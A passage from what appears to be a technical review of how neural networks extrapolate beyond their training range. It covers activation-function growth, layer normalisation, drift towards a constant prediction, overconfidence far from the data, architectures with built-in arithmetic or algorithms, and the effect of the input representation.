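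The third function, GELU, is common in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It equals x·Φ(x), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, so it looks like a smoothed ReLU: close to zero for large negative numbers and close to x for large positive ones. One might expect a GELU network to be flat on one side, as a single unit is. In fact it grew on both, because 34 of the 64 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, and each group took over on its own side. Two units with opposite weights show the effect:

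x·Φ(x) + (−x)·Φ(−x) = x·erf(x/√2),

which approaches |x| in both directions (erf is the error function, which runs from −1 to 1). The trained network had slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200, it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value at both is 40,000. In a wider test, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew on both sides, and the other one had ended up with only positive input weights.

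Transformers also contain layer normalisation, an operation that subtracts the mean from the numbers in a layer and divides them by their standard deviation. Far from the origin, doubling the input roughly doubles all of these numbers, and the division cancels the change. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single such operation anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a bound that depends on the training data and holds for every input. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the output grow without limit.

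They also trained finite networks on a sine, a straight line and a quadratic. The plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off. Layer normalisation therefore made the extrapolation worse for the straight line, where the plain network was right. Bounding the output prevents extreme values, which may be what matters in a robot's controller, but it doesn't make the predictions correct.

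### Drifting towards the average

In experiments with images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a different pattern, in which predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023). The constant is usually close to the output that would give the lowest average loss on the training set if the network ignored the input. For squared error, this is the average label. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes each gets a probability of 10%.

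They trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on shifted versions:

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | artificially corrupted photographs |
| ImageNet photographs | sketches and other artistic renditions |
| product pictures from OfficeHome | photos, clip art and paintings of similar objects |
| two sets of ImageNet-style classes (BREEDS) | the same classes with different subtypes |
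| skin images | images from patients in other countries |
| faces labelled with age (UTKFace) | blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users |

Kang and colleagues measured the shift by training a simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. The classifier scores 0.5 if it can't tell them apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, predictions generally moved closer to the constant, for three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

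They acknowledge that the score has limits. A subset of the training data with one unusual feature would get a high score even though the network handles it well. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because they kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about those anyway.

Kang and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, each layer's weight matrix responds mainly to the few directions that training representations use. Representations of shifted inputs point partly in other directions, so they shrink as they pass through the later layers. Second, once the signal from the input has faded, the output comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds. They measured both effects in networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using rotated digits and noisy photographs as shifted inputs. They also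 computed the last layers' output for an incoming signal of zero, and it was close to the best constant guess. The effects also appeared in a larger ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

A theorem supports part of this account. For deep ReLU networks without biases, on inputs of length at most 1, training favours weight matrices that respond almost entirely to a single direction, and a representation that misses this direction in any layer leads to a small output. The evidence that shifted inputs miss this direction comes from the measurements, not the theorem.

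Predictions do not always move towards the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to mislead the classifier, the predictions moved away from it and the representations grew instead of shrinking. In networks that estimate age from faces, predictions drifted towards the constant when the pictures were blurred, but rose instead as more pixels were replaced by random specks. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, in which case the specks strengthened a feature it relied on. A later section describes a related pull towards the average when image models predict an object's size or position.

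### Why both findings can be right

The two findings concern different ways of leaving the training data. In Theorem 1, the input grows without limit in a fixed direction. In the image experiments, the content changes but the pixel values stay between the same minimum and maximum.

The drift towards a constant and the growth along a line can both occur in the same network, such as a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying this network's input by any positive number α multiplies its output by the same number, so f(αx) = α·f(x). The output is therefore the length of the input times a value that depends only on the input's direction. Rotating a digit or adding noise mainly changes the direction, and most unfamiliar directions seem to give small values. But if an unfamiliar input of length 1 gives an output of 0.01, the same input scaled up 100,000 times gives 1,000.

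*Exactness at Inference* attributes the difference partly to normalisation layers and to softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Neither is enough to explain the drift, because it also occurred in networks without normalisation, and softmax doesn't push probabilities towards the average. Softmax only keeps them between 0 and 1, so a classifier can just as well approach 100% for one class.

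The drift is more relevant for images such as rotated digits, whose factors are outside the training range but whose pixel values are not. The straight line better describes what a plain ReLU network does when it predicts a number from a few physical measurements.

### Confidence far from the data

When a ReLU classifier's input grows along a line, its confidence usually approaches 100%. Softmax gives each class a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Once the input reaches the outermost linear region, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the next keeps growing. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 99.3% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at 20. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, unless two classes have exactly the same slopes in an outer region, which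 is very unlikely in a trained network.

They tested this on four image collections, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. First, they measured the average confidence on ordinary test images and on blurred noise. Then they took other noise images and multiplied all pixel values by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. Because this scaling produces invalid images, they also clipped the values back to the permitted range and checked how often the confidence was still above 95%.

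| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on blurred noise | Median factor for 99.9% | Still above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Confidence was lower on noise than on real images, which is consistent with the drift towards the average. But the drift was far from complete, since the CIFAR-10 network was 82.5% confident on noise, while the best constant guess would give each class 10%. The last column also shows that bounded pixel values do not guarantee low confidence. A factor of 8.1 pushes about seven in eight pixel values past the maximum, so the clipped images are mostly white, yet the network was still confident about nearly all of them.

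Neither a confidence threshold nor rescaling the scores after training can catch such inputs. Changing the training helps somewhat. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal probabilities to noise images and to the most misleading variants near each one. On CIFAR-10, confidence on noise fell to 10% with no loss of accuracy, and the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. On CIFAR-100, the factor did not change. Every network still reached 99.9% at some scale, as the theorem implies.

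Radial basis function networks, an older design, don't have this problem. Their units respond to how close an input is to particular training points, so when an input is far from all of those points, every score approaches zero and the classes become equally likely.

The drift can be useful if the constant guess is safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the best constant guess is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved towards these values and the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

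### From idealised networks to large ones

The argument from convex regions applies to any finite ReLU network, including convolutional ones. Theorems 1 and 2 are less general because they assume infinite width, where the features stay fixed during training, while in real networks they change. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, note that the best networks clearly outperform models with fixed random features, which suggests that training moves them far from their initialization.

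Pedro Domingos's 2020 formula does hold for finite networks. It expresses the trained network's output as its initial output plus a sum over the training examples, each weighted by the same kind of gradient similarity as in the NTK, but added up over the whole of training. Guo and colleagues extended it to common methods that train on random batches of data, though their proofs require smooth activation functions and so exclude ReLU. Because the similarities depend on the path training takes, the formula can't be used before training to predict what slope a network will have outside its range, or how soon the network will settle into that slope.

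The experiments that support Theorem 1 used networks with at most four layers and 512 units per layer. Large transformers are bigger, combine GELU or similar functions with layer normalisation and attention, and are not made of straight pieces. Ziomek and colleagues proved a bound that extends to many such designs if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation, but again only at infinite width. The bound also depends on how training proceeds. They show that some networks with layer normalisation have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still allow unlimited outputs.

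A language model's input is a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary. It can't be multiplied by a growing factor, so moving along a ray from the origin has no direct counterpart. An input is outside the training range when it is longer than any training sequence or combines familiar words in new ways.

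## Conditions under which extrapolation can be proved to work

Data from inside the training range can't determine how the true function behaves outside it, so every proof that a model extrapolates starts from an assumption about the true function, the noise or the model. Some of these assumptions are mild and support extrapolation only a short way past the boundary, while others support it much further but come close to specifying the true function there.

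### Leaving only linear steps to learn

A ReLU MLP's output soon becomes a straight line outside its training range, so it can extrapolate a linear function and little else. Xu and colleagues suggest building the nonlinear steps of a calculation into the network, so that the trained parts have only linear functions left to learn. They call this linear algorithmic alignment. Their Hypothesis 1 concerns a network with several MLPs that would compute the true function if suitable linear functions replaced the MLPs. It states that some training set from a limited range is enough for gradient descent to bring such a network as close as desired to the true function, including outside that range.

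The main examples are graph neural networks. A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, like towns connected by roads. The network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds. In each round, an MLP processes each neighbour's numbers together with the length of the connecting edge, and the network combines the results, usually by adding them.

Consider the shortest route from a starting node to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds it by repeating one update for each node u, where the minimum runs over its neighbours v:

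d_k(u) = min [ d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u) ].

Here d_k(u) is the shortest distance to u in at most k steps, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. A graph network that takes the smallest result instead of the sum computes

h_k(u) = min MLP( h_{k−1}(u), h_{k−1}(v), w(v, u) ).

The two updates match if the MLP learns to add two of its inputs. Suppose the edge from A to C has length 5, while the route through B has edges of length 2 and 1. The update for C is min(0 + 5, 2 + 1) = 3. If every edge is 100 times longer, it is min(500, 300) = 300. The MLP only has to extrapolate addition, because the minimum is built into the architecture and doesn't have to be learned. In a network that sums the results instead, the MLPs would have to learn to reproduce the effect of the minimum, which is nonlinear, and they would extrapolate it incorrectly.

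Xu and colleagues proved the hypothesis for a simpler task, finding a graph's maximum degree, the largest number of neighbours any node has. If all nodes have the same features, the inner MLP returns the same numbers for every edge, so adding them up at a node gives those numbers times the node's degree. Taking the largest value over all nodes then leaves each positive number times the maximum degree and each negative number times the minimum degree. The final MLP needs only a linear function to extract the answer. By Theorem 3, such a network, trained in the NTK regime, learns the maximum degree for all graphs if the training graphs are varied enough. Xu and colleagues also proved that a network that adds up the values of all nodes instead of taking the largest does not extrapolate well on this task.

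The theorem measures variety with four numbers for each training graph: the maximum degree, the minimum degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. Across the training set, these four-number vectors must span a four-dimensional space. For a simple chain of n nodes, the numbers are 2, 1, 2(n − 2) and 2. Only the third changes from one chain to another, so chains alone cannot span the space, however many there are. Training only on cycles or only on ladder-shaped graphs fails for the same reason.

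In experiments, networks with a built-in maximum or minimum had lower errors than those that used a sum, on graphs with unseen sizes, structures, edge lengths and node features. For maximum degree, training on cycles or ladders gave higher errors, as the theorem predicts. Training on complete graphs, in which every node is connected to every other, worked well, although these graphs violate the theorem's condition because their maximum and minimum degrees are always equal. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. For shortest paths, errors were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense.

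The nonlinear step can also go into the input. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the next velocity of several bodies that attract each other by gravity. The pull of body v on body u is proportional to

m_v (x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m is mass and x is position. Networks that received only masses, positions and velocities had to learn this formula, and extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then computed the expression for each pair of bodies and attached it to the edge between them. This added no information, but the next velocity became a linear function of the inputs, and the networks extrapolated better.

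Adding the new input in the example requires prior knowledge, since that input is essentially Newton's law of gravity. Building a minimum operation into the network requires less, but someone still has to know which algorithm solves the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest that self-supervised learning could provide the nonlinear step instead, if the unlabelled data extend past the range of the labelled data. They offer this, without proof, as a possible reason why pretrained language models perform better on unfamiliar inputs.

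### A known anchor plus a difference

Suppose the training inputs run from 0 to 10 and the new input is 14. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) rewrite such an input as a training input, called the anchor, plus a difference, for example 9 + 5. The anchor 9 is inside the training range, and a difference of 5 also occurs in training, for instance between 3 and 8, so only the combination is new. They call this approach transduction because it predicts by comparing the new input with a training example.

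A new combination of familiar parts is still unpredictable unless the parts combine in a simple way. Take the function 2^x, whose values for two anchors and two differences are:

| | Difference 0 | Difference 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 3 | 8 | 256 |
| Anchor 9 | 512 | outside the range |

If every entry is the product of one number that depends only on the anchor and another that depends only on the difference, the missing entry must be 512 × 256 / 8 = 16,384, which matches the true value, 2^14.

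Most functions need a sum of several such products. Netanyahu and colleagues therefore train one network to turn the anchor a into a list of numbers and another to turn the difference d into a list of the same length, and predict the sum of the products of matching entries. For x², three entries are enough, because

(a + d)² = a²·1 + a·2d + 1·d².

With a = 9 and d = 5, this is 81 + 90 + 25 = 196, the correct value for 14. The function is curved but bilinear in the two lists, meaning it is linear in each list when the other is held fixed.

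Their Theorem 1 requires the true function to have this form. The training pairs must cover every block of combinations except the missing one, as in the table, and the entries in the two lists must vary independently enough for the known blocks to determine the rest. If the training error is small enough, the mean squared error on the new combinations is then at most the training error multiplied by

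κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴),

where κ is larger when coverage is thinner, M is a limit on the size of the outputs, and σ is smaller when the entries vary less independently. With κ = 3 and M = σ, the factor is 585, so the guarantee is useful only when the training error is very small.

The method can also extrapolate only a limited distance. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 10, no two differ by more than 10, so no input above 20 can be written as a familiar anchor plus a familiar difference. In tests on functions of one variable, the predictions stayed accurate up to about one training-range width beyond the edge of the training range. They correctly continued periodic functions, a sawtooth, and a repeating pattern that grew in size. But Netanyahu and colleagues found the method "much less effective on polynomials", even when it was trained from −1 to 1 and tested only out to 1.6. The algebra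 for x² shows that suitable lists exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

On robotics tasks in simulation, the product form made most of the difference:

| Task | What was outside the range | Standard network | Anchor and difference in an ordinary network | Anchor and difference in product form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping bottles, mugs and teapots | orientation, position and size | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
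| Reaching | target position | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing an object | target position | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking a ball | mass of the ball | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Moving a ball with a robotic hand | target position | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

The numbers are average errors. A plain linear model did as well as the product form on the reaching task, with an error of 0.007, but was far worse on the other tasks.

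Transduction needs inputs whose differences are meaningful. Subtracting one target position from another gives the movement between them, but subtracting the pixels of one photograph from those of another doesn't give the movement of the object they show. For the grasping task, Netanyahu and colleagues first compressed each object's shape with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They leave open whether a network can learn a representation with meaningful differences for more complex data.

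Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, apply the same idea to whole tasks. In one example, the training data contain the paths of cannonballs fired at speeds from 30 to 60, and the new task is to predict the path at 65. Their model learns from pairs of slower shots how the path changes when the speed increases by 5, then applies that change to the known path at 60.

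Ousherovitch and Wang compared the new method with ordinary networks on families of functions whose parameters were outside the training range. The ordinary networks tended to level off near the edge of the training tasks, even when they received the true parameters. Ousherovitch and Wang call this boundary saturation. For quadratic functions, the ordinary networks' mean squared error was about 118,000, compared with 733 for the new method. The gain was fivefold for sine waves with a trend (0.25 against 0.051) and small for exponentials (1.11 against 0.80). The term "boundary saturation" describes the failure but doesn't explain it, since a straight-line continuation of a steepening curve would also fall short.

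Ousherovitch and Wang also fine-tuned language models to work out the result of combining two text operations, such as interlacing a word with its reverse and then removing the vowels. On new combinations, ordinary fine-tuning was correct 19.8% of the time, and step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over 16 attempts was correct 30.2% of the time. The new method reached 45.3%, or 76.0% when someone supplied the right pair of operations, so much of the remaining difficulty is in choosing the pair.

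This extension needs more information than the original method. It uses a few labelled examples from the new task to choose the anchor and the change. For combined operations, it also needs training data that record how the tasks are related. The labelled examples play a similar role to a strip of data from past the boundary, although the ordinary networks in these comparisons also received them.

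### Noise that reaches past the boundary

Regression usually assumes that noise is added to the output, y = g(x) + η. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, consider noise that enters before the function, y = g(x + η). For example, x might be the dose of a drug that a doctor prescribes, x + η the dose the patient absorbs, and y the patient's response. Some patients prescribed the highest dose in the data absorb more than that, so their responses contain information about g beyond the training range.

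Suppose g(x) = x², the prescribed doses go up to 10, and η is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. The argument then has three steps.

1. The median response at each dose x is g(x), because g is increasing and the median of the noise is zero. This gives g up to 10.
2. At a dose of 8, three quarters of the responses are below 81, which is g(9). Three quarters of the noise values are therefore below 1. Other percentiles give the rest of the noise distribution.
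3. At a dose of 10, three quarters of the responses are below 121. Since the matching noise value is 1, g(11) must be 121. The largest responses are near 144, which gives g(12).

Theorem 2 generalises this. If g always increases or always decreases near the boundary, and symmetric noise is added to the input before g is applied, the distribution of the training data determines g up to the largest training input plus the largest noise value, so larger noise extends that range. Ordinary regression can't use this information because it fits only the average or a single percentile at each x, and any increasing function with the right values up to 10 fits equally well.

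To fit the whole distribution, Shen and Meinshausen give a network the input x and a random number ε, and train it to minimise the average of

|y − g(x, ε)| − ½|g(x, ε) − g(x, ε′)|,

where ε′ is a second random number. The first term is small when the network's samples are close to the observed outputs. The second rewards samples that differ from one another, which stops the network from always returning the median. The average loss is lowest when the network's samples have the same distribution as the data.

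This result is consistent with the earlier proof that data from inside the range can't separate functions that agree there. That proof assumed noise added to the output, whereas here the noise is added to the input, so the responses at a dose of 10 are measurements of g at points between 8 and 12. The data therefore include measurements a short way past the boundary, although nobody knows which response belongs to which point.

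The strip is limited, and how far into it a prediction can extend depends on the quantity being predicted. In the example, the median response can be predicted for doses up to 12, but the 75th percentile only up to 11, because at dose x it equals g(x + 1). The mean response at a dose of 11 depends on values of g up to 13, so it is only partly determined.

If the noise comes after the function, the guarantee no longer holds. Shen and Meinshausen analyse this for a quadratic function with only two different training inputs, where their method approaches the straight line through the two points. For x² + x with training inputs of 1 and 3, the line is 5x − 3. At x = 10, it gives 47 instead of 110, a large error but not an arbitrary one. The assumption that noise comes before the function can be partly tested inside the training range, because such noise scatters the outputs more where the function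 is steeper.

They also tried the method on air pollution measurements, predicting nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons after training on the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon readings. Its predictions followed the data for some distance past the training range, then began to diverge. Ordinary regression with the same networks gave predictions that varied widely between runs, more so in networks with more layers.

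### Hidden factors, and limits on the error

These arguments apply to quantities such as dose, mass and position. In photographs and video, such factors are hidden in the pixels, so a guarantee also requires proof that the encoder recovers them. According to Ousherovitch and Wang, Saengkyongam and colleagues showed in 2024 that data can determine the effects of interventions outside the training range when the hidden factors follow linear causal mechanisms.

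For example, suppose a camera films a sample whose temperature rises by 2 degrees for each watt of heating. If the encoder returns the temperature, a line fitted between 0 and 10 watts also gives the right value at 15. The encoder can use a different scale or zero point, because the relationship stays linear. But if it returns the cube of the temperature, the relationship is curved and the fitted line is wrong at 15 watts. The guarantee therefore requires the encoder to recover the factor up to a linear change, not just to keep enough information to determine the factor within the training range.

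A different assumption covers new combinations of familiar values. If an image is the sum of one picture for each object, its pixels have the form p(ball) + q(box), a special case of the product form above with lists of two entries. An image with both objects moved then equals the image with only the ball moved, plus the image with only the box moved, minus the original. The sum fails where one object hides the other, and it doesn't help with a ball larger than any in the training images.

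As Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, point out, causal and noise-based guarantees of this kind show that an answer is determined but not how large the error will be. They obtain a limit on the error by restricting the functions the model can use to weighted sums of a fixed list of features, such as the powers of x up to some degree. If the difference between the true function and the fitted one is also such a sum, then

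error outside ≤ λ × error inside,

where both errors are mean squared errors and λ is the largest ratio between them that any such sum can have. A computer can find λ from the inputs alone, before anyone has measured an output outside the range.

For training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 1 and 2, λ is about 14 for straight lines and 254 for quadratics. A more flexible model may fit better inside the training range, but an error of the same size there can become much larger outside it. For polynomials, Wei and colleagues show that the limit on this growth increases no faster than a fixed power of the distance between the two regions.

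The tests covered five physical systems whose behaviour changes at a critical point, such as a magnet that loses its magnetisation above a certain temperature. After training on one side of the point, polynomials extrapolated to the other side better than an MLP in four of the five systems. In one of them, a model of an electron moving through a vibrating crystal, the polynomials' normalised error was 0.0033, against 0.30 for the MLP. The formal guarantee covers only the magnet, where the free energy is a polynomial. In the other systems, the limit held in the tests, but its assumption is only approximately true.

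### Does success require the true mechanism?

*Exactness at Inference* proposes a condition that would cover all these cases. It argues that a model generalises outside its training data only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that produced the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism, so the two agree for every valid input, not just those someone has checked.

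The best evidence that extrapolation depends on whether a network can represent the function exactly is that ReLU networks can extrapolate |x|, which they can represent exactly, but not x², which they can't. If too little data or poor training were the main cause of failure, we would expect them to fail on both.

Another experiment in the paper uses the function sin(x² + y²), with training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points out to 4. Replacing the ReLUs with sine functions reduced the training loss by a factor of ten or more, but the error at distances outside the training range stayed above 1, although the function never exceeds 1. A computer search over formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) and was accurate up to rounding error. Without sine among its building blocks, the search returned a wrong formula, so its success also depended on what a person had supplied.

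The condition applies separately to each part of a calculation. In the paper's example, a network computes the distance r from the origin exactly and then uses an MLP to learn 1/r². At unseen angles, its error was 0.046, about the same as in training, because the angle is not an input to the MLP. At unseen distances, its error was 4.88, twice that of an ordinary network. Building in one part of the structure therefore does not prevent errors where the learned part has to extrapolate.

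Whether the condition is necessary depends on what counts as success. A model that must be exactly right at any distance from the training range has to compute the same function as the true mechanism, so the condition is necessary almost by definition. There are several exceptions if small errors over a limited distance are acceptable.

- When the true function levels off, a network of sigmoid units can stay close to it simply because it levels off too. The paper accepts this exception.
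- A GELU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 stays fairly close to the curve out to 6, and its large errors come farther out.
- In the one system where the MLP did best in the tests by Wei and colleagues, a fluid heated from below, the temperature profile stops depending on the heating once the heating is weak enough. The MLP's output also stopped changing, which happened to be nearly right.
- For a mixture of two liquids, whose free energy is not a polynomial, polynomials had a normalised error of only 0.0014 across the critical point. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarities to the training points, had an error of less than one in a million.

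The last case counts most against the stronger claim, because neither model contains the true formula and the result doesn't depend on the function levelling off.

The paper calls its criterion "not a theorem" and lists findings that would refute it. One is a model that can't represent the mechanism exactly, but whose error outside the training range keeps shrinking with more data. Engression seems to do this over a short distance. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, under their assumptions, its estimate of a smooth increasing function converges to the true function slightly past the boundary as the data grow. A defender of the criterion could reply that the noise had already placed observations there. On the evidence so far, the criterion is a good guide to which models stay accurate at any distance, but too strict as a requirement for useful extrapolation.

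### Physical laws compared with networks

Physical laws are the standard example of models that hold far beyond the data they were based on. The Navier–Stokes equations describe both smooth and turbulent flow, but a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow badly. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) describes the same contrast in forecasting, where large networks pretrained on many kinds of time series can be less accurate than simple linear or seasonal models over long periods.

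They attribute the difference to what they call structural variability, which they measure through the differential equations that a model's building blocks satisfy. Sine and cosine count as the same structure because both satisfy y″ = −y, while an exponential counts as a different one because it satisfies y′ = y. They argue that a model with too little variety among its building blocks can't follow other kinds of functions.

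Differential equations also help to explain when transduction works. If a function satisfies a linear equation with constant coefficients, its value at a + d is always a finite sum of products of the kind that Netanyahu and colleagues require, with at most as many products as the order of the equation. The exponential needs one product and the sine needs two:

sin(a + d) = sin a · cos d + cos a · sin d.

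The function x² satisfies y‴ = 0 and needs three. In each case, the same rule for moving from one point to another holds everywhere, so a model that has learned it inside the training range can apply it outside.

The paper's proofs cover less than its explanation does. The first proof assumes that all of a model's building blocks satisfy one fixed linear equation, which is not true of ordinary networks. It shows that some smooth function fits the data but is far from anything the model can produce, though that difference could be between the training points just as well as outside them. The second shows that tanh and sigmoid networks level off far from the data, but not how soon, because that depends on the trained weights.

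Dakhmouche and Gorji tested their idea by combining sigmoid networks of different depths into one model. Its mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. On electricity data, it improved the shortest forecasts by about 23% (15.0 to 11.5) but the longest by only 1% (12.2 to 12.0).

On the tanh function, the combined model had an error of 0.0076, worse than the 0.0018 of a standard sigmoid network. A sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so the standard network could already represent the function exactly, and more variety did not help. This result fits the exactness criterion better than it fits the idea of structural variability. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes equations work for turbulent flow because they describe it correctly, and a wrong equation with equally varied solutions would not work.

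## Experiments with numbers and formulas: changing only the input representation

If extrapolation depends on the representation, changing the representation alone should change a network's errors outside the training range. Experimenters can test this directly with known functions, whose true values can be computed at any distance from that range. They can keep the data, the network and the training procedure the same, change only the form of the input, and compare the predictions with the true values.

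### Early tests on copying

Researchers were already separating interpolation from extrapolation in the early 1990s. After MLPs gave strange results in a diagnosis application, *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers* (Barnard and Wessels, 1992) argued that the application was a poor match for the technique, since some tasks need only interpolation and others also need extrapolation. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (1993), a thread on the internet forum Usenet, Choy asked whether a network trained on cos x between −π and π would follow the cosine outside that range. The computer scientist Bill Armstrong replied that it almost certainly wouldn't, and that the best hope was a constant −1, the cosine's value at both ends of the range. Warren Sarle, of the software company SAS, said the only way he knew to make a network continue a periodic function was to build it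 from periodic units, which he called "really cheating".

Many early tests used the identity function, where the network only has to return its input. In one example, the inputs are four-digit binary codes, and every training code ends in 0. Marcus (2003) notes that answering 1110 to the new code 1111 is consistent with such data, and that some networks give that answer. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so it never adjusts the weights attached to a digit that is always 0 in training.

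Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, trained MLPs on the identity function and found that the input coding markedly affected extrapolation. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) examines a related task, judging whether two symbols are the same. In a one-hot code, each symbol has its own input, which is 1 for that symbol and 0 for all others. Training never adjusts the weights for a symbol missing from the training data, and the networks could not generalise to such symbols. They partly succeeded with a distributed code, which represents each symbol as a pattern across shared inputs.

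Trask and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers through a single input, so the way the numbers were coded does not explain why the networks failed outside their training range. They averaged results over 100 networks for each of several activation functions and tested inputs from −20 to 20. Errors outside the training range were larger for more sharply curved functions. Sigmoid and tanh networks failed consistently, while networks using PReLU, a ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs, did somewhat better.

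### Arithmetic built into the network

Trask and colleagues responded with two new kinds of layer. The first, the neural accumulator, multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix

W = tanh(Ŵ) · σ(M̂),

where training adjusts Ŵ and M̂, the product is taken entry by entry, and σ is the sigmoid. Every entry of W lies between −1 and 1, and the formula favours values near −1, 0 and 1. The layer therefore tends to add, subtract or ignore its inputs without rescaling them.

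The second layer, the neural arithmetic logic unit or NALU, computes

y = g · Wx + (1 − g) · exp(W log(|x| + ε)),

where g is a learned switch between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. The first half adds and subtracts. The second half multiplies and divides by adding and subtracting logarithms, so 3 × 4 becomes exp(log 3 + log 4) = 12.

In one test, the networks had to pick out two quantities, a and b, from a longer list of numbers and combine them. In this table, 0 is a perfect score and 100 is the error of an untrained network.

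| Task | MLP, inside range | MLP, outside | Accumulator, outside | NALU, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.2 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a − b | 0.0 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a × b | 3.2 | 10.1 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| a / b | 4.2 | 37.2 | 61.3 | 0.7 |
| a² | 0.7 | 47.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| √a | 0.5 | 10.3 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

A plain linear model also scored 0.0 on addition and subtraction, so those tasks did not require the accumulator's special weights. The NALU's advantage was in the other four tasks.

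The NALU was less reliable elsewhere. When the numbers arrived one at a time, it scored above 999 on division outside the training range, meaning its error was at least ten times that of an untrained network. Trask and colleagues point out that division magnifies small errors when the denominator is close to zero. The multiplying half also uses |x|, which discards signs, so it gives the same result for −3 × 4 as for 3 × 4. When trained to add up ten images of digits and tested on 1,000, the NALU was off by 249 on average, compared with 57 for the simpler accumulator and 201 for an ordinary recurrent network with tanh units.

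*Neural Status Registers* (2020) introduces a similar unit for comparing numbers. Faber and Wattenhofer trained an MLP to tell which of two integers between −10 and 9 is larger, then tested it on pairs of larger numbers at most 5 apart. Its accuracy was 100% for numbers around 100, 71% around 10,000 and about 49% around 100,000, no better than guessing. This is probably because the MLP must learn two weights that cancel exactly. With weights of 1 and −0.9999, the difference between 100,000 and 100,003 is computed as about +7 instead of −3.

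The new unit has the subtraction built in and was right every time for numbers up to 13 digits or more, but its accuracy was 93% when testing whether two numbers are equal. It needs a scaling constant suited to the smallest difference in the data, and it didn't learn at all when that constant was badly chosen. Faber and Wattenhofer also had to give it several redundant copies of the comparison, because a single copy did not always learn to test for equality.

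### A sine in two representations

The logarithm inside the NALU changes the representation, and a modeller can also do this before the network receives the input. Aguilar and colleagues ran a series of experiments on this, the simplest of which uses sin x, with 128 noiseless training points between −π and π and 128 test points between π and 3π. An MLP with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units receives either x or the pair (sin x, cos x). The error is the mean absolute error as a percentage of the mean absolute true value, so a model that always returned zero would have an error of 100%.

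| Model | x, inside range | x, outside | (sin x, cos x), inside | (sin x, cos x), outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.3% | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 0.2% | 226.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | – | 8.9% | – | 1.0% |
| Linear regression | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two MLPs fit the training range equally well, but outside it the MLP that receives x as the pair (sin x, cos x) had about 1/520 the error of the other. For example, the test input x = 5 and the input 5 − 2π ≈ −1.28, which is inside the training range, both become (−0.959, 0.284). The MLP must therefore return the same output for both, which is correct for a sine. It only has to interpolate on the circle, so its lower error does not come from better extrapolation.

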